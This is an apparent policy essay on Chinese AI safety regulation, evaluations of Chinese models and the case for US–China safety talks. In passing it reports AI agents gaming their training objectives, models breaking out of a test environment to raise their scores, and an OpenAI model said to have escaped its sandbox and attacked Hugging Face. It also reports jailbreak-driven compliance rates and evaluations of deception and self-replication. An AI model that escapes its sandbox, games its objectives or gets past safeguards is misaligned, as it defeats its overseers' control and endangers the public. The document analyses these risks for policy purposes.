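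Colville compares the pledge with standards that the CAC released three months later. Ten of the 17 companies contributed to them, and because drafting had begun by February 2024, he reasons that the signatories knew the standards were coming when they made the pledge. The standards list 31 main risks. Some match international concerns, but the first listed are violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body central to the drafting, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

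Companies cannot legally launch a model in China until they have registered it with the CAC and met the regulator's standards. To check the results, Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and praised government policy instead. Alibaba's model suggested some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. He concludes that the companies probably understood the pledge as part of a Party-led system that puts political security first.

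His evidence is strong on the rules but weaker on what the companies meant. Any Chinese developer would want a say in standards that it must obey, whatever it thinks about catastrophe. The pledge also closely follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on severe risks, which companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The overlap does show which obligation matters more to the companies, because they cannot launch a product if they fail the CAC's tests but can apparently ignore the pledge without penalty.

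Prioritizing content security does not rule out concern about catastrophe, because one testing system can to some extent serve both. A regulator that already requires thousands of test questions could add some about nerve agents. CAICT has done something similar with its AI Safety Benchmark, which originally covered content, resistance to manipulation and applications. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests of AI agents.

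A question bank only measures what a model will say. To find out whether an agent can break into a network or will resist being switched off, testers have to give it tools, put it in a simulated environment and watch what it does. Refusals are also poor protection in an open model, because users can retrain it to stop refusing. The two kinds of testing also compete for staff and computing power. If Sheehan is right that compliance work already crowds out voluntary tests, Colville's point about priorities matters more than his point about what the pledge means.

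Beijing may also turn to other dangers once it feels secure about speech. In Sheehan's view, it first controlled political content on the internet, then used the technology for economic growth, and only later dealt with wider social effects. He dates the control phase for AI to 2021–2023 and thinks the last phase is just beginning. Julian Gewirtz, the former White House official, made a similar comparison with China's internet companies. The state mostly left them alone as long as they censored, then cracked down on the whole sector when it saw systemic risks. For AI, he said, "that other shoe has to drop".

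### What tests of Chinese models have found

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory carried out the most ambitious Chinese evaluation of frontier risks, using a framework it had written with Concordia. It tested 18 Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each area, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which developers should suspend work or deployment. No model crossed a red line, though this result applies only to models that are now more than a year old. AI Frontiers considers the evaluation a significant advance and points out that the laboratory used testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute. In this case, at least, Western safety work directly influenced Chinese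 practice.

Later results are more worrying. Concordia's monitoring platform gives each model a risk index that combines its dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers early results, reported that the highest recorded index rose over a year by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed consistently low. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold (*AI Safety in China*). The August figures came from a new version of the platform, so some of the increase may reflect a change in method.

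Governments on both sides have found weak safeguards in Chinese models. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls, so a Chinese reader might suspect its motives.

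But CAICT, a Chinese state body, published similar findings two months later. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that the models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to trick them. CAICT's willingness to publish such results about leading national companies supports the advocates' case, but the results suggest that the companies had not treated misuse as urgent.

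The companies' record on their own promises is also poor. By October 2025 none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was uneven too. When CnAISDA presented a slightly stronger version of the December 2024 pledge in July 2025, DeepSeek did not sign. In May 2026 Sheehan judged that Chinese laboratories lag far behind American ones in testing. His judgement carries extra weight because he has good reason to present Chinese practice favourably.

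Chinese companies have shown some signs of change since then. Between September and late October 2026, Concordia's newsletter covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on cyberattacks in the Kimi models, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their training objectives. If these measures last, Sheehan's judgement will need revising. But they are voluntary, and a company can drop them when a competitor gets ahead.

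Chinese officials also acknowledge the gap in testing. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre said that routine professional testing of guardrails, poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components urgently needed improvement. He was talking about ordinary compliance, so more demanding tests for deception or autonomous attack are probably further behind.

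### How high Beijing ranks these dangers

In November 2025 CAICT published a method for prioritizing risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because the harm would be extreme but was unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots ranked higher. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. This is a defensible way to allocate a limited budget, but it depends on noticing when the probability changes. CAICT's benchmark has the same weakness in practice, because the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test the rest.

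Visitors to the July 2026 conference in Shanghai came away with different impressions. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing for the Asia Society, reported that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Triolo, in the same publication, saw a "major evolution in thinking" and called Xi's remarks on AI safety at the conference groundbreaking. Their accounts differ partly because Graylin's sources were mostly companies and people familiar with the regulators, while Triolo concentrated on institutes that study and test for risk. Both could be accurate if the institutes have grown quickly without yet changing what companies do.

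Graylin's description of the regulators was out of date within two months. On 10 September Concordia reported that the CAC had warned about loss of control and AI in biology, and Framework 3.0 appeared four days later. These warnings carry more weight than CAICT's ranking because they are more recent and the body that approves models issued or backed them. They have not yet led to a requirement to test for either risk before release.

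It is hard to say how much of this change came from worried scientists. One possible link is Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* says he warned in July that self-improving AI could escape human control, and the preface to Framework 3.0 raises a similar concern. But events may have mattered more. TC260 mentions models that broke out of a test environment and entered real external systems to improve their scores. This sounds like an incident that summer in which, by Triolo's account, an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

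Beijing's reaction to OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026, also suggests that visible problems get quick attention. The industry ministry warned about security flaws on 5 February. By late March the cybersecurity emergency team had issued advice too, as had the Ministry of State Security in its "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 then drafted a guide to installing and using the program safely. The scientists may have helped officials respond, since officials need experts who can explain an incident when it happens, but this is a smaller role than persuading the state to act before one occurs.

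Sheehan and Gewirtz disagree about whether Beijing will come to fear terrorists and criminals armed with AI. Sheehan suggested, in what he called a "half-baked take", that Chinese leaders do not feel besieged by foreign terrorists as Americans do. In his view, they associate terrorism with a domestic ethnic group, and their main foreign fear is the United States. Gewirtz thought this was wrong and said he could think of no regime that plans for the worst case as intensively as Xi's. He attributed its lack of concern about chemical and biological attacks to doubts about how much AI would add to existing means of carrying them out.

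If Gewirtz is right, the concern should grow as the models improve. Evidence since late 2025 slightly supports him. A government white paper in November 2025 called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", and the regulator's warning about biology followed ten months later. But neither shows that Beijing is thinking of non-state attackers. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, added that people in China can barely discuss terrorism in public, so the scarcity of such discussion proves little.

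Jeffrey Ding has pointed to China's safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power as a reason not to assume that it will be reckless with AI. The comparison counts against a blanket assumption of recklessness, because both industries are dangerous and the state wanted both to grow fast. But a plane crash is obvious and an airline regulator can ground the fleet, while a model's ability to help with a weapon may go unnoticed until someone uses it. Zhou's working group writes standards and cannot stop a release. The CAC can, by refusing to register a model, but so far it has used registration mainly to police content.

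## Whether talks with Chinese experts would reduce the danger

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer to protect its own security, whatever the other does, and limited exchanges would help both do this better. The two governments would not need to trust each other or promise anything. Sheehan admits that this approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

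Engaging Chinese experts works only if a failure in China could hurt Americans, if some safety knowledge can help Chinese laboratories without making them much more competitive, and if officials can learn something from people whose claims they do not accept on trust.

### Harm that crosses borders

Even McGuire accepts that a failure in China could hurt Americans. He writes that both countries could face catastrophe if terrorists used an AI model to make a biological weapon. *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a Foreign Affairs essay by Knight and Singer (2026), adds the risk of attacks on power grids and hospital networks. Open models dominate Chinese AI, so an attacker anywhere in the world can download one.

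It is less clear that talks would prevent such harm. Advice helps a laboratory that does not know how to test its model, but not one that knows the model is weak and releases it anyway to keep up with competitors.

Knight and Singer offer a hopeful precedent from gene editing. When He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, revealed in 2018 that he had secretly altered the DNA of twin babies, scientists around the world condemned him. China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that pass to offspring, and brought many of its ethics rules into line with Western ones, "at least on paper". But China had little to lose, because editing babies gave it no obvious commercial or military advantage. Testing an AI model thoroughly, by contrast, can delay its release while competitors go ahead.

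### When sharing a technique pays

Some techniques that make a model safer also make it more useful. Sheehan suggests weighing one effect against the other. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. His percentages are only an example, since nobody can measure safety that precisely. The comparison also leaves out how much harm Chinese models would otherwise do and how much a small gain in Chinese capability would hurt the United States.

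Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that accidents and misuse involving Chinese models would do Americans 100 units of harm a year, and that each 1% of extra Chinese capability would do them another 5. The United States should share a technique if the harm avoided exceeds the harm added. With Sheehan's percentages, sharing would avoid 25 units of harm and add 10. Each row of the table below changes one assumption.

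| Assumption changed | Harm avoided | Harm from added capability | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 10 | Yes |
| Each 1% of capability does 15 units of harm | 25 | 30 | No |
| The technique adds 6% to capability | 25 | 30 | No |
| Chinese models would do only 30 units of harm | 7.5 | 10 | No |
| Laboratories have a 30% chance of using the technique for safety, but gain the capability anyway | 7.5 | 10 | No |
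| China responds by using AI a third more in dangerous settings | 0 | 10 | No |

Sheehan and McGuire could both accept this rule and still disagree, because they would use different numbers in it. McGuire thinks Chinese cyberattacks and military operations that use AI may soon be the largest security threat to the United States, so he would give a lot of weight to every 1% of capability.

The last row illustrates a worry in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND. Better "seatbelts and brakes" could encourage China to drive faster. An army that thinks its AI is reliable will give it more important work, and a one-third rise in use in dangerous settings would cancel a 25% improvement in safety. RAND partly accepts the reply that China's skilled researchers will discover most techniques anyway, but argues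 that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up.

### The precedent of nuclear locks

*Permissive action links* (PALs) are coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. After American engineers developed them, the US government had to decide whether to share them with its rivals. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who publishes ChinAI, compared four cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of how states share nuclear safety technology.

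The United States gave the Soviet Union basic information about permissive action links (PALs), which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, in the early 1960s. In the 1990s it worked with Russia on more complicated ways of protecting warheads and nuclear material. It did not share PALs with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after 2001, although it helped Pakistan guard its weapons in other ways.

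Ding's explanation depends partly on how complicated the technology is. The idea of a coded lock is easy to pass on, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that Americans could explain early PALs without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Complex techniques depend on know-how that engineers acquire by working together, so Ding finds that the two sides' engineers need regular contact before they can share such techniques. RAND similarly concludes that a lack of earlier contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour it.

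This is a good reason to start technical contacts before a crisis. But Ding has only four cases, and the United States is the donor in all of them. American and Russian engineers also worked together when relations between their governments were unusually good, so it is hard to tell how much the contact itself achieved.

The comparison with AI is weaker in other ways. A technique for controlling an AI model may well make the model more useful, whereas a PAL does not make a bomb more powerful. The United States also had a working PAL to offer, but by Sheehan's own account even leading AI scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. And private companies hold much of the relevant know-how in the United States, so they would be teaching their competitors.

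The failure with Pakistan may be more instructive than the successes. According to RAND, American officials feared that better launch controls would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness and so increase the overall risk, which is the same problem as in the last row of the table.

### What to share and what to withhold

RAND is the most cautious about technical exchange, because many safety techniques have other uses. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it respect freedom and equality, or repeat Communist Party ideology. Developers can use a test of a model's hacking ability to teach it to hack. Even research into how models work internally has inspired more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips.

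RAND would therefore limit the talks to subjects such as risk management, red lines and incident reporting. It adds that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because China's three AI regulations at the time all required some form of it.

Knight and Singer would go further and have the two countries discuss how to test models. The two sides could compare ways of organising *red teams*, groups that attack a model to find its weaknesses. They could also discuss how to run laboratory studies that measure whether AI helps people make dangerous substances, including which harmless experiments can stand in for dangerous ones. But neither side would reveal the prompts that get a model to misbehave or the biological knowledge that makes an answer dangerous. The two sides would share ideas about safeguards outside the model, such as content filters, but nothing that requires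 access to its inner workings.

Bucknall and colleagues, who include Scott Singer, assess each area of research against four risks. Cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They conclude that protocols and research on verification are less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations, though they would not rule out either of the latter. Much of what Knight and Singer want to share about testing is a protocol, since it covers how to set up a test but not the test's contents, so their support for sharing it conflicts less with this conclusion than it seems to.

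Verification deserves more attention than it usually gets in this debate. It means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Without it, neither government could tell whether the other was keeping an agreement. But inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security, and a partner could hide a flaw in the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find such flaws.

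A simpler objection to sharing methods through talks is that if a method is safe to give to a rival, its owner can usually publish it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, used Britain's testing software without waiting for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. Talks are more useful for passing on the know-how that Ding describes, and for warnings that a government would share with another government but would not want hackers to see.

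### Learning from people you do not trust

Sheehan thinks talks also reveal how well the other side understands a risk. If Chinese officials say they are testing for that risk, Americans cannot take their word for it, but a few detailed questions will often show whether the officials have thought seriously about it. He argues that without such information, leaders in each country will assume the other country is neglecting safety to win the race.

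Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, makes a tougher version of this argument. She says in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that talks show Americans where China is going with AI and where it is vulnerable, and she mentions exploiting those weaknesses. Her argument may persuade hawks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese engineers a reason to say as little as possible.

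Better information will not always slow the AI race. As Sheehan acknowledges, frontier safety research is newer in China than in the United States, so an honest Chinese delegation might confirm some American fears. A well-informed delegation could also mislead its hosts, because the experts who understand a risk best often have no power over what companies release.

Kimmel asked two groups which of twelve topics an official dialogue could make progress on. The seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work were more optimistic about almost every topic. The sample is tiny and came from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals. But the former officials' experience of negotiating with Beijing is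 more relevant to how official talks will go.

### McGuire's objection

McGuire led work on US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and had earlier specialised in arms control with Russia. He argues that fear of falling further behind the United States drives China's AI policy much more than fear of terrorists with dangerous models. Before the May 2026 summit, he put the gap at about eight months. In his view, China therefore treats safety talks as a way to get chips and other technology that would help it catch up.

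He also expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI as arms control, which it deeply distrusts. Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China has also never been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on a hotline and nuclear testing within a year of that crisis, after earlier negotiations had achieved nothing.

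McGuire also argues that even if China signed an agreement on AI safety, nobody could verify it and China would probably not keep it. Kimmel favours talks but notes that the two governments' 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage was short-lived and impossible to enforce. McGuire accepts the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons but thinks it is probably unique, because he can think of no other military use of AI that both sides would give up.

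He still supports talks, as long as they deal only with safety and Washington tightens export controls at the same time. He estimates that closing the loopholes could stretch the American lead to 18 or 24 months. If China then gave up hope of catching up and feared what American models could do, it would have a reason to negotiate and comply.

This is a strong argument against relying on Chinese promises, but a much weaker one against Sheehan's proposal, which doesn't ask for any. Even if China came to the talks mainly to complain about chips, it could still learn something useful about testing for biological risks. McGuire's best reply is that China might also learn something that helps it build more capable models.

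### Geneva and chips for safety

McGuire and Singer agree that the American technical experts at the 2024 Geneva talks faced Chinese diplomats, but draw opposite lessons. McGuire concludes that Beijing sees such talks as a way to get more American technology. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations, and that a narrower one is possible now that China has invested more in safety. Knight and Singer would bring in researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory so that technical experts from both countries can talk to each other.

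The contrast between American engineers and Chinese diplomats is probably overstated. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that American officials had raised China's "misuse of AI" while the Chinese protested against US restrictions, so both governments raised political complaints. One meeting cannot show whether the Chinese delegation reflected a settled policy or a poor choice of people. If Beijing again sends mainly diplomats to the next meeting, after two years of building up its own expertise, McGuire's reading will look much stronger.

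Both sides reject *chips for safety*, a deal in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety measures. McGuire opposes it because it would help China catch up and leave the United States hoping for good behaviour. Singer says Washington should refuse such a deal in 2026 as it did in 2024. Sheehan thinks safety work needs a lasting desire to solve the problem, so a half-hearted concession to a foreign government would not work. He would walk away from talks if Chinese officials wanted to discuss only chips.

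MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour looser controls, but in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* they propose a modest exchange of technical practice with no negotiation over chips.

### Would maximum pressure work?

McGuire's plan depends on China becoming more willing to negotiate as it falls further behind. China's nuclear policy suggests otherwise, since Kimmel observes that the country appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. He considers this the closer parallel to AI. If fear of falling behind already drives Beijing's policy, a wider gap may make it try harder to catch up for years before it gives up.

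McGuire also says that nobody could verify an agreement today, but that superior American models would later make China afraid of detection. He does not explain how the models would detect cheating. Washington would also have to accept limits on its own AI when it was furthest ahead. Trump gave little sign of wanting that in Shenzhen, where EconoTimes reported that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

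New US export rules provided a small test of whether pressure drives Beijing away from talks. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them to China. It also required data centres anywhere in the world to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Beijing condemned the rules and threatened countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

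Two days later, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug. The meeting also produced the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced.

Tighter controls did not drive Beijing away from the dialogue, at least that week, but they were not why it took part, because the two presidents had already agreed to the dialogue in May. The military understanding, if it holds, would be evidence against McGuire's view that nuclear weapons are a unique case.

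Pressure may also become less effective over time. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Beijing does not want to depend on American chips and that export controls only speed up its move to Chinese ones. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence. If China will not buy the chips on offer, Washington gains little by threatening to withhold them. But Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, and McGuire expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Controls can therefore slow China for some time even if they never persuade it to negotiate.

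### The Entity List and military ties

Some of the Chinese experts whom advocates want to meet work for institutions that the US government links to China's People's Liberation Army. In March 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which Huang Tiejun chairs, on its Entity List. BAAI was one of 80 additions announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). In the Federal Register, the department accused BAAI of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American products to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes".

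BAAI called the decision unjustified, saying that its research is open to the public and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). Neither point really answers the accusation, because an army can use public research and an institute can work on both safety and weapons.

The listing requires a licence to supply BAAI with goods, software or technology that fall under US export rules, but it does not forbid conversation. Published research falls outside those rules, so an American may discuss a public paper with Huang. Sharing unpublished testing code might require a licence. AI Frontiers notes that the boundaries are unclear for a subject as technical as AI and expects a chilling effect. A university lawyer who is unsure will probably advise a researcher not to travel. The listing may also last a long time,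 because the responsible committee can add an institution by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove it (Federal Register, 2025).

The research-security case for staying away applies even if Chinese scientists are honest. A sincere safety researcher may have colleagues who work for the military, and a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations and citizens to help the state's intelligence work. Better control over a model also makes it more useful to an army. And if Ding is right that complex know-how passes between engineers through regular contact, the meetings that teach the most about safety are also the most likely to leak other know-how. Bucknall and colleagues say guidance for academics often requires checking a guest's military links, but this will not prevent a colleague from using what the guest learns.

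Advocates reply that avoiding every such institution would exclude some of the most influential people. BAAI belongs to CnAISDA and is one of the main places where Beijing's AI researchers meet. The Russian laboratories that worked with Americans in the 1990s were worth working with because they had designed nuclear weapons. Advocates can therefore argue for controlling what Americans disclose, regardless of who attends. This argument is convincing for a discussion of red lines or published tests, but much less so for months of joint technical work.

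Washington could make the safer exchanges easier without taking BAAI off the list. In 2020 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to share certain technology with Huawei, which is also on the list, for setting technical standards, because uncertainty about the rules had kept American engineers out of standards meetings. A similar exception could cover incident reporting and test protocols but leave out code and model internals.
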